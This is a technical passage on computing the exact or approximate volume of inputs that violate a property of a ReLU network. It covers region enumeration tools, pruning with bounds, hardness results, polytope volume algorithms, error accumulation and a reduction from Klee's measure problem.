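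Interval bounds can be loose because they treat each neuron's output as if it varied independently of the others. Linear bounds track how the outputs depend on the inputs. If a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line that meets the ReLU function at both ends of the interval.

In the half of the unit square where x₁ > x₂, the true maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 1. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 1 for each term, and so 2 for the sum. Linear bounds give a tighter limit. In this region h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂, and h₂ is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the sum is at most 3/2, a value the bound reaches at the corner (1, 0).

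Fixing stable neurons makes the search faster but doesn't remove any regions, since a stable neuron never cuts the box. Bounds on the output can remove many regions at once. In the trace, one side of the first cut is the half of the square where x₁ ≤ x₂. There h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so k₁ is at most 1/2, k₂ is 0 and y can't exceed 1/2. The procedure can discard this half after testing a single neuron, without finding the three regions inside it.

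The rest of the search also gets shorter. In the bottom triangle, k₁ is off where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1/2. There y is at most 1/4, so the procedure can discard that part before testing k₂. It can also discard the part of the right triangle where k₁ is off. It still has to cut the part of the right triangle where k₁ is on along x₁ − x₂ = 1/4, and it discards the side where k₂ is off. The procedure needs six tests instead of 14 and leaves only the two regions that contain violations.

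A bound can also show that every input in a piece violates the property. If the property required y to be greater than 1/2, every input in the half with x₁ ≤ x₂ would violate it. The procedure could then add that half's area, 1/2, without cutting it further. The half is convex and doesn't overlap any other piece, so it can be a single term in the sum even though it consists of three activation regions.

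If a piece contains both violating and harmless inputs, bounds can't classify it as a whole, so the search has to keep cutting until the network is affine on the piece. How much work pruning avoids therefore depends on how many regions the boundary of the violating set passes through, and on how early the bounds become tight enough to classify the other pieces.

### No stopping at the first counterexample

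An ordinary verifier can stop as soon as it finds one violating input. To find the violation closest to a given input, Xu and colleagues can shrink the search area after each violation they find, because points farther away no longer matter. Neither shortcut works for computing the total volume of violations, because any skipped region may contain part of that volume.

Hyperlyve's main purpose is to check neural Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controlled system settles at its target because the function's value falls along every path. Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which took first and second place in VNN-COMP 2026, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers. On an early version of a function for a two-joint robot arm, all three tools found a counterexample within 3 seconds. Hyperlyve needed 136 seconds to check every region, and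 found violations in 545 of them.

On a later version that violated the conditions in only one region, Hyperlyve took 13 seconds to reach that region and 125 seconds to check every region. α,β-CROWN took almost 53 minutes to find the counterexample, and Vibecheck didn't find it within an hour. When violations are rare, listing every region can evidently be faster than searching for a single violation. The conditions for a Lyapunov function also involve the system's equations, which may be nonlinear, so the violating part of a region isn't always a polytope. But Hyperlyve can return the regions alone, and a volume routine could start from those if the property is defined by linear inequalities.

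A program can also save work by listing only the regions that touch the edge of the violating set. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does this for neural barrier functions, whose sign marks which states of a system count as safe. Its program picks one safe and one unsafe point and checks regions along the line between them until it finds one where the function reaches zero. It then flips neurons one at a time and uses linear programs to keep only neighbouring regions that also contain points where the function is zero.

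That list isn't enough to compute the volume of violations, because it leaves out regions that lie entirely on the unsafe side, whose whole volume counts. The walk also stays on one connected part of the boundary, so it would miss a separate component of the unsafe set. Zhang and colleagues assume that the safe and unsafe sets are each connected, and repeat the search for every component when this doesn't hold. To find unknown components, we have to cover the whole box, either with a full walk or by cutting and discarding.

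SEEV also reduces the number of boundary regions during training by penalizing differences between the activation patterns of points near the boundary. For a spacecraft problem with six inputs and a network with four layers of eight neurons, the number fell from 6,371 to 627, and the function still covered as much of the safe region. With two layers of 16 neurons, verification was infeasible without the penalty, and the boundary crossed 13,930 regions under the strongest penalty. An engineer computing a violating volume could use the same kind of penalty, because bounds can't discard the boundary regions.

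### How fast current tools are

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with the two other tools they knew of that return exact inequalities for each region: Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), published in 2025, and Relucent, the software behind *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*. All three ran on a 64-core processor with a one-hour limit. The table gives the running times in seconds.

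| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 5 of 128 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 4 of 256, 2 of 16, 1 of 8 | 280,217 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 77.6 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 3 of 16 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 of 50 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| Lyapunov function for an epidemic model | 6 | 3 of 8 | 284 | wrong result | 3.0 | 4.6 |
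| LunarLander | 8 | 2 of 64 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 2 of 256 | 6,370,164 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 940.2 |

The paper's headline speed-up of more than 150 times is over Relucent on ACAS Xu. Hyperlyve is about 44 times as fast as RPM on the same network. On each of the three networks with fewer than 1,000 regions, Hyperlyve takes 4.6 seconds and is slower than one of the competing tools. RPM returned a wrong result for the epidemic model because too many hyperplanes pass through the origin.

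On the Rejoin network, Hyperlyve found about 6,800 regions per second. The largest networks in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, with about 5 million regions, took up to twelve hours on 32 processors, or a little over 100 regions per second.

The table also shows how much the number of regions depends on the input box. A network with five inputs and 300 neurons was forecast to have 2.0 × 10¹⁰ regions in the whole input space. Hyperlyve would need about a month and a half to list that many at its ACAS Xu speed. In the box that Yarbrough and colleagues tested, the network had 39,835 regions, about one for every 500,000 in the forecast.

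Zhang and colleagues measured the time to list and verify the boundary regions on a desktop computer. For a network with eight inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, SEEV took 22.4 seconds to process 3,984 regions, while three other methods each ran for more than three hours without finishing. For a network with two inputs and two layers of 512 neurons, SEEV took 3.3 seconds. The boundary of that network crossed only 15 regions, although even a single layer of 1,024 neurons can divide the plane into as many as 524,801. A wide network therefore need not have a complicated boundary.

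### What the hardness results exclude

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a region. Their proof starts from counting the cells of an arrangement of hyperplanes through the origin, which was already known to be #P-complete. They build a network that sums max(0, wᵢ · x) over all the hyperplanes, where wᵢ is the normal vector of the i-th hyperplane, oriented so that one chosen point lies on the positive side of every hyperplane. The network then has a different gradient on each cell, so the numbers of cells, activation regions and linear regions are equal. All the cells meet at the origin, so restricting the count to a box around the origin doesn't make the problem easier.

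If the usual conjectures hold, therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can count the regions of every one-layer network when the number of inputs may grow. For a fixed number of inputs d, a single layer of N neurons has at most about N^d/d! regions, and the cutting procedure lists them in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm could estimate the one-layer count to within a polynomial factor.

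Stargalla and colleagues show that even roughly estimating the number of regions is hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. With two hidden layers, deciding whether the network has more than one region is already NP-hard. These results apply to the four definitions of a region that depend only on the network's function. They don't cover activation regions, because a network has more than one activation region whenever some first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight.

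We can still learn something about the violating volume from the construction behind these results. It turns a logical formula with d variables into a network with d inputs, where an input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The network outputs max(0, ε − distances − penalties), where ε = 1/(d + 1), the distances are from each input to the nearer of 0 and 1, and each clause of the formula that isn't satisfied adds a penalty. The output is positive for some input exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

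Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 0. The number of violating pieces K is then zero if the formula can't be satisfied, and at least one if it can. An algorithm that listed all violating pieces in time polynomial in the network's size and K would therefore solve satisfiability in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP. Pruning may bring the amount of computation close to K for many networks, but it can't for all of them. By contrast, cutting and walking both take time polynomial in the network's size and R.

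The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^{o(n)} time, so the exponent of the running time must grow at least in proportion to n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula can be satisfied when each of its clauses has three variables or negated variables. Because the construction needs only one input per variable, Stargalla and colleagues conclude that, if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can count the linear regions of every network with two hidden layers in 2^{o(d)} time. The same argument applies to deciding whether K is zero.

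In a paper for ICLR 2026, Froese and colleagues prove a stronger result under the same hypothesis. They show that methods that simply enumerate the regions are essentially optimal in the worst case for several verification problems. This doesn't rule out speedups like Hyperlyve's, since a program can be 150 times as fast as another and still have a running time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

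## Measuring each region and adding up the errors

The programs in the previous section return each region as a list of linear inequalities, and the property adds one or more inequalities to the list. We still have to compute the volume of the set each list describes. This is routine when the network has only a few inputs, but the computation required grows steeply with the number of inputs, even for a single region.

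### One region in three dimensions

The standard exact method removes the redundant inequalities, finds the corners, cuts the polytope into simplices and adds up their volumes. A simplex in d dimensions is a polytope with d + 1 corners, such as a triangle in the plane or a tetrahedron in space. As *Volume of Hypercubes Clipped by Hyperplanes and Combinatorial Identities* (2015) recalls, the simplex with corners v₀, …, v_d has the volume

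|det(v₁ − v₀, …, v_d − v₀)| / d!.

An example network has three inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden neurons with the pre-activations x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₃ and x₃. Its output is y = h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃, and the property to check is that y never exceeds 1. In the region where all three neurons are on, y = x₁ + x₂. The part of this region that violates the property is therefore defined by ten inequalities: three from the neurons, six from the input bounds, and x₁ + x₂ > 1.

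Four of them are redundant. The neurons and the box both require x₃ ≥ 0 (ignoring the boundary, which has no volume), so one copy can be dropped. The condition x₁ ≥ 0 follows from x₁ ≥ x₃ and x₃ ≥ 0, and x₂ ≥ 0 follows likewise. The condition x₃ ≤ 1 follows from x₃ ≤ x₁ and x₁ ≤ 1.

A corner is a point where at least three of the six remaining planes meet and the other inequalities hold. Testing all 20 triples of planes gives five corners:

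A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0), C = (1, 1, 0), D = (1, 1, 1), E = (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

*On the volume of the polytope of doubly stochastic matrices* describes the usual recipe for cutting a polytope into simplices. Choose a corner, cut every facet that doesn't contain it into simplices by the same recipe, and join each of these to the chosen corner. Here all six facets are triangles, so they need no further cutting. Only BCD and BDE don't contain A, which leaves two tetrahedra:

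- ABCD has a determinant of size 1 and a volume of 1/6.
- ABDE has a determinant of size 1/2 and a volume of 1/12.

The violating piece has volume 1/4. As a check, the whole region is a pyramid with a square base and volume 1/3, and the part with no violation, where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, is a tetrahedron of volume 1/12, which leaves 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4.

Starting from C gives three tetrahedra of volume 1/12 instead of two. *Convergence analysis for Lasserre's measure-based hierarchy of upper bounds for polynomial optimization* (2014) notes that finding the smallest possible number of simplices is NP-hard even in three dimensions. For some polytopes, every choice gives exponentially many simplices. The recipe cuts a d-dimensional cube into d! simplices, which is 120 for five inputs and 3,628,800 for ten.

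### Signed pieces and current software

Some exact methods avoid a full list of simplices by subtracting as well as adding. Suppose we want the area of the part of the unit square where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3/2. Without the upper limits on x₁ and x₂, the conditions x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3/2 describe a triangle of area 9/8, two corners of which stick out of the square. Subtracting the two protruding triangles, each of area 1/8, leaves 7/8. For a unit cube in d dimensions and a condition a · x ≤ b with positive weights, the same idea gives

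volume = (1 / (d! a₁ ⋯ a_d)) · Σ_S (−1)^|S| · max(0, b − Σ_{i∈S} aᵢ)^d,

where S runs over all 2^d sets of inputs. Jim Lawrence's method of 1991 extends signed decompositions to general polytopes.

The choice of method for a polytope depends partly on how we describe the polytope. Lasserre and Zeron, in *A new algorithm for the volume of a convex polytope*, sort the exact methods by whether they need the inequalities, the corners or both. Lasserre's method needs only the inequalities, which the listing programs provide. With generic weights, each region is a simple polytope, meaning that exactly d facets meet at each corner, as in a cube. Simple polytopes can have few facets but very many corners. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Algebraic Volume for Polytope Arise from Ehrhart Theory*, write that every earlier exact method was impractical either for simple polytopes or for those whose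 facets are all simplices, and propose one meant to handle both.

Two established programs are vinci, which works in floating-point arithmetic, and Normaliz, which works with exact fractions. Bruns (2021), in *Polytope volume in Normaliz*, recommends ordinary triangulation for polytopes with few corners and many facets, and Lawrence's method for those with very few facets and many corners. In between, Normaliz works down from the polytope to its facets, their facets and so on, and computes each shared face only once. These are Bruns's times for Lawrence's method with 32 parallel threads:

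| Polytope | Dimension | Inequalities | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 20 | 40 | 7 seconds |
| Cube | 24 | 48 | 2.2 minutes |
| Cube | 28 | 56 | 62 minutes |
| Voting problem | 119 | 124 | 70 seconds |
| Voting problem | 119 | 125 | 1.7 hours |
| Voting problem | 119 | 126 | 11.2 hours |

Dimension 119 is feasible because the voting polytopes are almost simplices. A simplex of that dimension has 120 facets, and the easiest of the three polytopes has only four more inequalities than that, though each further one multiplies the time. An input box has 2d facets, so a region that touches most of them resembles the cubes in the table much more closely. Normaliz normally detects a cube and computes its volume at once, but Bruns bypassed that shortcut for the test. If each region with 28 inputs took an hour, summing over thousands of them would be infeasible.

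### Why one region can be hard

For a fixed number of inputs d, computing a region's exact volume takes polynomial time. A polytope defined by m inequalities has at most C(m, d) corners, and the number of simplices needed to divide it up is also polynomial in m. In five dimensions, a region with ten facets has at most 252 candidate corners to test.

If d can grow, the problem is #P-hard, as Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988. Gunluk (2026) stresses in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* that it is hard even for a unit cube cut by a single half-space. A network with one hidden neuron can produce this case. If y = max(0, b − a · x) and the property is that y never exceeds 0, the violating set is the part of the cube where a · x < b. The network has at most two activation regions and one violating piece, but computing the exact violating volume is still #P-hard.

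György Elekes, and later Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, proved in the 1980s that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of a body's volume to better than an exponential factor if it can only check whether a given point lies in the body (a membership oracle). This result doesn't apply to an activation region, because we know its inequalities. According to *Deterministic approximation for the volume of the truncated fractional matching polytope* (2024), there seems to be no lower bound on the time needed for polytopes given by their facets. Even so, the best factor that *Deterministically approximating the volume of a Kostka polytope* (2025) reports finding for general polytopes in deterministic polynomial time is exp(O(d log d)), which is useless for estimating a violation rate.

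Volumes are easier to approximate in some special cases. Gunluk gives a deterministic algorithm that approximates the volume of a cube cut by a fixed number of constraints to any chosen relative accuracy. For linear constraints, all weights must be non-negative. A single neuron can always meet this requirement, because replacing xᵢ by 1 − xᵢ changes the sign of that input's weight. Several neurons can meet it only if the same replacements work for all of them, which trained weights will rarely allow.

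### Volumes from random walks

In 1991, Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan published a randomized algorithm that approximates the volume of any convex body in polynomial time. Drawing random points from a box around the polytope isn't enough, because the polytope may fill only a tiny share of the box. In 20 dimensions, even a ball fills only about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the cube around it.

The algorithm instead builds up the volume of the polytope P in small steps. It starts with a ball of known volume inside P and repeatedly enlarges the radius by a factor of 2^(1/d). Let Kᵢ be the part of P inside the i-th ball. Each Kᵢ has at most twice the volume of the one before, so a moderate number of random points from Kᵢ is enough to estimate the ratio of the two volumes. Multiplying the volume of the first ball by all the ratios gives the volume of P. To draw the points, the algorithm takes a random walk that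 rejects every step out of Kᵢ.

The first analysis, from 1989, gave a count of about d²³ steps, according to the history in *Convergence Rate of Riemannian Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Faster Polytope Volume Computation* (2017). By 2015 the count was down to d³ for bodies that are already well-rounded, meaning roughly equally wide in every direction. The faster method, by Ben Cousins and Santosh Vempala, replaces the growing balls with Gaussian densities restricted to the polytope, which start narrow and gradually widen until they are almost uniform.

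For general bodies, the remaining obstacle was rounding, the change of coordinates that makes a body well-rounded. Liu, Stepin and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding*, removed it in October 2026 with an algorithm that needs about d³ membership queries. The best known bound for estimating any convex body's volume to a relative error of ε is therefore

about d³/ε² queries,

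apart from logarithmic factors. The previous bound, d^3.5 + d³/ε², was larger only when ε exceeded about d^(−1/4), so the new result matters most for rough estimates. A violating volume with many pieces needs a great many of those.

Even a rough estimate requires at least about d² queries. Rademacher and Vempala proved this first, and *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026) derives it again from a different construction. The quantum algorithm that Zhang describes in *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds for Quantum Convex-Body Volume Estimation* (2026) would need about d^2.5 + d^1.5/ε queries.

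For a polytope with m inequalities, each query takes about md arithmetic operations, for a total of about md⁴/ε². The 2017 paper uses the inequalities directly instead of relying only on membership queries, and its method takes about m²d^2.04/ε² operations, ignoring factors that depend on the length of the input numbers. With m = 2d, this grows like d^4.04 instead of d⁵. All these bounds omit constants, which can be large, so exact triangulation is the natural choice for five inputs.

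### How the errors add up

Let v₁, …, v_K be the true volumes of the pieces and V their sum. If every estimate is within a relative error ε, so that piece i is off by at most εvᵢ, the total is off by at most

εv₁ + … + εv_K = εV.

If we measure the volume of each of a million pieces to within 1%, their total is also within 1%. Dividing by the volume of the box adds no error, because we know that volume exactly.

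This argument holds only if every term is non-negative. In a sum with mixed signs, the errors can add up to ε times the sum of the absolute values, which can be far larger than the sum itself. Subtracting the correct part of a region from the whole therefore works poorly when violations are rare.

Adding up the violating pieces directly avoids this problem, but it returns if a signed formula is used to measure a single piece. For example, with 30 inputs and the condition x₁ + … + x₃₀ ≤ 15, the volume is 1/2 by symmetry, but the signed formula reaches it by adding and subtracting terms as large as 4,300. The problem is much worse for harder polytopes. *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections* (Bruns and Ichim, 2021) reports a polytope with a volume of 1.26 × 10⁻²⁵ for which vinci's version of Lawrence's method returned 9.29 × 10⁻⁸, about 7 × 10¹⁷ times too large. Another method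 in vinci, which works through the faces, got the volume right.

### The price of being sure about every piece

Estimates from random walks also have some probability of exceeding their error limit. If each of the K pieces fails with probability at most δ/K, the whole calculation fails with probability at most δ, because the probability that any piece fails is at most the sum of the K separate probabilities.

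Making the estimate for one piece that reliable takes relatively few repetitions. Suppose one run succeeds with probability 3/4, and we take the median of k independent runs. The median can be outside the error limit only if at least half of the runs are, which by Hoeffding's inequality has probability at most e^(−k/8). So k = 8 ln(K/δ) runs are enough to bring the failure probability for each piece down to δ/K. For δ = 1%, that is 37 runs for a single piece and 148 runs per piece for a million pieces. Going from one piece to a million therefore multiplies the work by a million for the additional pieces and by about four for the additional runs per piece.

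We can avoid even this factor if the estimates are independent and right on average. Suppose each has a standard deviation of at most σvᵢ. The variance of the total is then at most σ²(v₁² + … + v_K²), which is never more than σ²V². By Chebyshev's inequality, the total is within 2σV of the true total with probability at least 3/4. We can repeat the whole sum 8 ln(1/δ) times, a number that doesn't depend on K, and take the median of the totals. Random walks produce slightly biased estimates, so the bias has to be small compared with σ.

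### Spending effort on the large pieces

Measuring every piece to the same relative accuracy wastes effort, because a 50% error in a tiny piece hardly affects the total. VolCE, a tool described in *A Tool for Computing and Estimating the Volume of the Solution Space* (2015), first estimates the volume of every piece from a small, fixed number of random points. It then draws more points in a second round, and the number for each piece depends on how its first estimate compares with the largest one.

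A short calculation shows how much this can save. Take as a unit the work for a rough estimate of one piece, about d³ queries, so that a relative error of εᵢ costs 1/εᵢ² units. Uniform accuracy ε then costs K/ε² units. Now give piece i only vᵢ/(Vε²) units, but never less than one. Its variance is at most vᵢVε², and these variances add up to at most V²ε², so the total still has a relative standard deviation of at most ε. The work is at most

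K + 1/ε² units.

With 10,000 pieces and ε = 1%, this is 20,000 units instead of 100 million. The calculation assumes that the estimates are independent and nearly unbiased, and that the first round is accurate enough to distinguish large pieces from small ones.

Some pieces need no volume computation. Solving two linear programs per input gives that input's smallest and largest values on a piece, and together these ranges form a box that contains the piece. Suppose the measured pieces add up to exactly 0.0300, and the boxes around all the others have a total volume of 0.0004. The violating volume must then lie between 0.0300 and 0.0304. Boxes work poorly for slanted pieces, since the box around a thin strip along the diagonal of a square is the whole square.

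Tools that work from logical formulas often have to handle overlapping pieces. *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* (2025) estimates the volume of each polytope, then samples again to find the volume of their union. Activation regions don't overlap, so their volumes can be added without this second step.

### Facets and slivers

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023) sampled points to find regions and counted the facets of each region. In an untrained network with three inputs and four layers of 40 neurons, most regions had between four and ten facets. In a network with five inputs and two layers of 20 neurons, trained to predict which COVID-19 patients were at high risk, no region they found had more than 22 facets. For a small image classifier with 784 inputs, a random search found an average of 1,677 facets per region, out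 of 26,796 inequalities. This is close to 2d = 1,568, the limit on the average derived in the previous section for fully connected networks.

Points drawn at random land mostly in large regions, so these counts are less informative about small ones. This matters little here because large regions usually contribute most of the volume.

A polytope with few facets has corners that are easier to find, but it may still need many simplices. Fan and colleagues wrongly assume that a polytope never needs more simplices than it has facets. A five-dimensional cube has 10 facets, but dividing it into simplices that use only its corners takes at least 24, because each fills at most 5/120 of the cube's volume.

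Very thin regions cause numerical problems. For example, the lines x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 10⁻⁶(x₁ − 1/2) bound a sliver in the plane, and an error of 10⁻¹² in the second line's constant moves their intersection by 10⁻⁶. A linear programming solver also accepts small violations of its constraints, so it may treat a narrow region as empty or an empty one as nonempty.

We can bound the total volume of the discarded slivers, but the bound is sometimes too large to be useful. Keith Ball proved that any flat slice through a unit cube, in any dimension, has a volume of at most √2. A region of width w inside the cube therefore has a volume of at most √2 · w, and a million discarded slivers of width 10⁻⁹ have a total volume of at most 0.0014. An error of that size would be negligible if the violation rate were 30%, but it would be 1,400 times a violation rate of one in a million.

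Thin regions also slow down random walks, which is why *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025) describes rounding as an often necessary first step. In a rectangle of length 1 and width 10⁻⁶, a walk has to take steps of about 10⁻⁶ to stay inside, and it needs around 10¹² of them to get from one end to the other. Rounding stretches the short side by a factor of a million, which turns the rectangle into a square. We then measure the square's area and divide by a million.

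Finding the right stretch requires samples from the unrounded body. To get them, Liu and colleagues use a sampler that follows a particle as it travels in straight lines and bounces off the boundary. The computation it needs grows with the ratio of the body's length to its width, rather than with the square of that ratio.

### Volumes that count as proofs

If the answer has to be a proof, small rounding errors matter too. Floating-point weights are rational numbers, so every activation region has rational corners and a rational volume. Exact arithmetic can therefore give the true violating volume of the network treated as a mathematical function. A computer running the network rounds at every step, so the function it evaluates differs slightly from the mathematical one.

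Adding the volumes exactly is difficult because the fractions grow. In the easiest of the three voting problems with 119 dimensions, the exact answer has a numerator and denominator of about 70 digits each. For the largest problems, Bruns reports that exact addition could create fractions that fill gigabytes. In such cases, Normaliz computes each simplex volume exactly but cuts it off after 100 decimal places before adding. With T simplices, the total error is at most T × 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In the problem with 124 inequalities, T is 6,572,904, so the error is below 10⁻⁹³. This bound holds whatever the signs of the terms, because the limit on each term's error is absolute, not relative to the term's size.

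A proof also has to justify leaving out the regions that the program excluded. Gokavarapu gives certificates for this that anyone can check in exact arithmetic without trusting the solver. The certificate that a system Ax ≤ b has no solution is a set of non-negative multipliers λ with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0, which combine the inequalities into the contradiction 0 ≤ λᵀb < 0. At most d + 1 of the multipliers need to be nonzero. Similar multipliers prove that an inequality is redundant. In the three-dimensional example, −x₁ ≤ 0 is redundant because it is the sum of x₃ − x₁ ≤ 0 and −x₃ ≤ 0, so both multipliers are 1.

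An upper bound on the violating volume requires such a certificate for every discarded pattern or group of patterns. A lower bound only requires showing that the measured pieces are disjoint and contain only violations.

### Gaussian and other non-uniform inputs

If the inputs are not uniform, each volume becomes the integral of a probability density over the same polytope. These integrals are still non-negative, so the same reasoning about adding errors applies. A region now counts as large if its probability is large, so a crude bound may be enough for a region with a huge volume but a very low probability.

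The calculation remains exact when the density is a polynomial. For a density that is linear in x, the integral over a simplex is the simplex's volume times the density at the average of its corners. Suppose the density in the three-dimensional example is 2x₁, so larger values of x₁ are more likely. The average of x₁ over the corners is 3/4 for ABCD and 5/8 for ABDE. The violating piece then has probability 2(1/6 · 3/4 + 1/12 · 5/8) = 17/48, or about 35%, compared with 25% under a uniform density.

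*Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) builds a general verification method on integrals of this kind. The density can be piecewise polynomial, and polynomials can approximate any density as closely as needed. The computation needed for exact integration grows only polynomially with the degree, but every boundary between pieces of the density can split activation regions further and add terms to the sum.

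No such formula exists for the Gaussian probability of a general polytope. For a single half-space, however, a · x is normally distributed, so the probability that a · x < b is one value of the normal distribution function. The one-neuron problem that is #P-hard for uniform inputs in a cube is therefore easy for Gaussian inputs that aren't restricted to a box. With several neurons, the region is an intersection of half-spaces, and we generally need numerical integration or random sampling.

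We can still get guaranteed bounds on a polytope's probability. Within the polytope, a Gaussian density is smallest at one of the corners and largest at the point nearest the Gaussian's mean, with distance measured in standard deviations. Multiplying the polytope's volume by these two densities gives a lower and an upper bound. If the three inputs in the example are independent standard normal variables, the density on the violating piece is smallest at D and largest at (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the piece's probability is between 0.0035 and 0.0124. Cutting the piece into smaller ones narrows the range.

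Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so in principle the sum covers the regions of the whole space, and there can be far more of these than in a box. But for five independent standard normal inputs, the chance that any falls outside −6 to 6 is below 10⁻⁸, so we can list only the regions inside that box and add 10⁻⁸ to the upper bound.

Random-walk methods need little change to measure a region under a Gaussian distribution. The cooling method for uniform volumes already passes through Gaussians restricted to the polytope, so it can stop when it reaches the required Gaussian. A linear change of variables makes correlated Gaussian inputs independent and maps each activation region to another polytope, so the same method applies.

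## Whether the number of regions replaces overlap as the main cost

Summing over regions avoids correcting for overlap, but the sum can have an enormous number of terms. As before, the total running time is the time to find R regions plus the time to measure K violating pieces. If bounds discard harmless parts of the box early, the number of pieces the search visits replaces R.

Finding the 2.0 × 10¹⁰ regions forecast for a network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons takes about 230 days on one processor core, at one millisecond per region. With ten inputs, it takes about 45 million years. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the time by about 32 for five inputs and about 1,000 for ten.

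One millisecond per region is optimistic for current software. Hyperlyve took about 13 milliseconds of core time per region on the ACAS Xu network, assuming all 64 cores were busy. At that speed, the calculation for five inputs would take about eight core-years. The box that Yarbrough and colleagues tested has far fewer regions, which would take only 40 seconds in total at one millisecond each.

### A union of boxes as a violating set

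We can test whether disjoint pieces make the problem easier by turning Klee's measure problem, which is entirely about overlap, into a network. Klee's problem is to compute the volume of the union of n boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes. Victor Klee posed it in 1977 for intervals on a line, according to *Adaptive Computation of the Klee's Measure in High Dimensions* (2015).

Let box k run from lₖᵢ to uₖᵢ in input i, and define

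gₖ(x) = the smallest of the 2d numbers xᵢ − lₖᵢ and uₖᵢ − xᵢ,

f(x) = the largest of g₁(x), …, gₙ(x).

Inside box k, gₖ(x) is the distance to the nearest face, so it is positive. Outside the box, at least one of the 2d numbers is negative, so gₖ(x) is negative too. Therefore f(x) is positive exactly when x is in the interior of at least one box. If the property is that f never exceeds 0, the volume of inputs that violate it is the volume of the union of the boxes.

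A ReLU network computes f exactly by comparing two numbers at a time, using

min(p, q) = p − max(0, p − q)  and  max(p, q) = p + max(0, q − p).

To carry p through a layer, the network uses p = max(0, p) − max(0, −p), so each comparison takes three neurons. The 2dn − 1 comparisons therefore take roughly 6dn hidden neurons. Many comparisons can share a layer, as in the rounds of a tournament, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of dn.

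For example, suppose one square in the plane runs from 0 to 2 in both inputs and another runs from 1 to 3. Inclusion-exclusion gives the area of their union in three terms, 4 + 4 − 1 = 7. The network instead cuts the union along the line x₁ + x₂ = 3, where the distances to the two squares' nearest faces are equal. It also cuts each square along its diagonals, where the nearest face changes. This gives eight pieces with different affine outputs, four of area 1 and four of area 3/4, which add up to 7. The activation regions can be smaller still, because the network also compares distances that don't affect the output. This method avoids subtracting the overlap, but the sum has at least eight terms instead of three.

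The number of regions can grow very quickly. In one example, the network has ten inputs between 0 and 1, and nine thin slabs cross the input cube in each direction, with space between parallel slabs and between the outermost slabs and the cube's faces. These 90 boxes leave ten gaps per input, and so 10¹⁰ separate holes. No activation region can contain points from two holes, because it would also contain the line segment between them. That segment crosses a slab, where f is positive, but f is affine on each region, and an affine function that is at most zero at both ends of a segment can't be positive in between. The network therefore has more than 10¹⁰ regions, although it has fewer than 6,000 neurons.

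Inclusion-exclusion has almost the same number of terms. Two slabs in the same direction never meet, so an intersection is non-empty exactly when it uses at most one slab per direction. There are 10¹⁰ − 1 such intersections, so cutting the cube into disjoint regions saves no work here. Yet the volume takes one line to compute. If every slab has width 0.01, the gaps in each direction add up to 0.91, so the holes have total volume 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39 and the union has volume 0.61.

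### Boxes that encode a formula

That shortcut depends on the regular pattern of the slabs. For boxes in general, computing the exact volume of the union is #P-hard, and we can prove this with logical formulas in disjunctive normal form. Such a formula is an "or" of terms, each of which is an "and" of variables and negated variables.

Give each of the d variables one input between 0 and 1, and turn each term into a box. If the term contains the variable, the box runs from 1/2 to 1 in that input. If it contains the negated variable, the box runs from 0 to 1/2, and if it contains neither, from 0 to 1. The cube consists of 2^d smaller cubes of side 1/2, one for each assignment of true and false. A small cube lies in a term's box exactly when its assignment satisfies the term, so

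number of satisfying assignments = 2^d × volume of the union.

For example, "x₁ and x₂, or x₂ and x₃" gives two boxes of volume 1/4 that overlap in a cube of volume 1/8. The union has volume 3/8, and three of the eight assignments satisfy the formula.

Counting these assignments is #P-hard, so computing the union's volume and computing the exact violating volume of the network built from the boxes are also #P-hard. *Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects* (Bringmann and Friedrich, 2008) uses a similar encoding to prove that computing the volume of a union of boxes is #P-hard. All the boxes in that proof share one corner, so the problem is hard even with that restriction.

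Computing the exact volume of a single polytope is also #P-hard, but the hardness here comes entirely from combining the boxes, since the volume of each box is the product of its d side lengths. The network replaces the boxes with disjoint regions. For some formulas, those regions must be too numerous to list or too complicated to measure in polynomial time, unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time.

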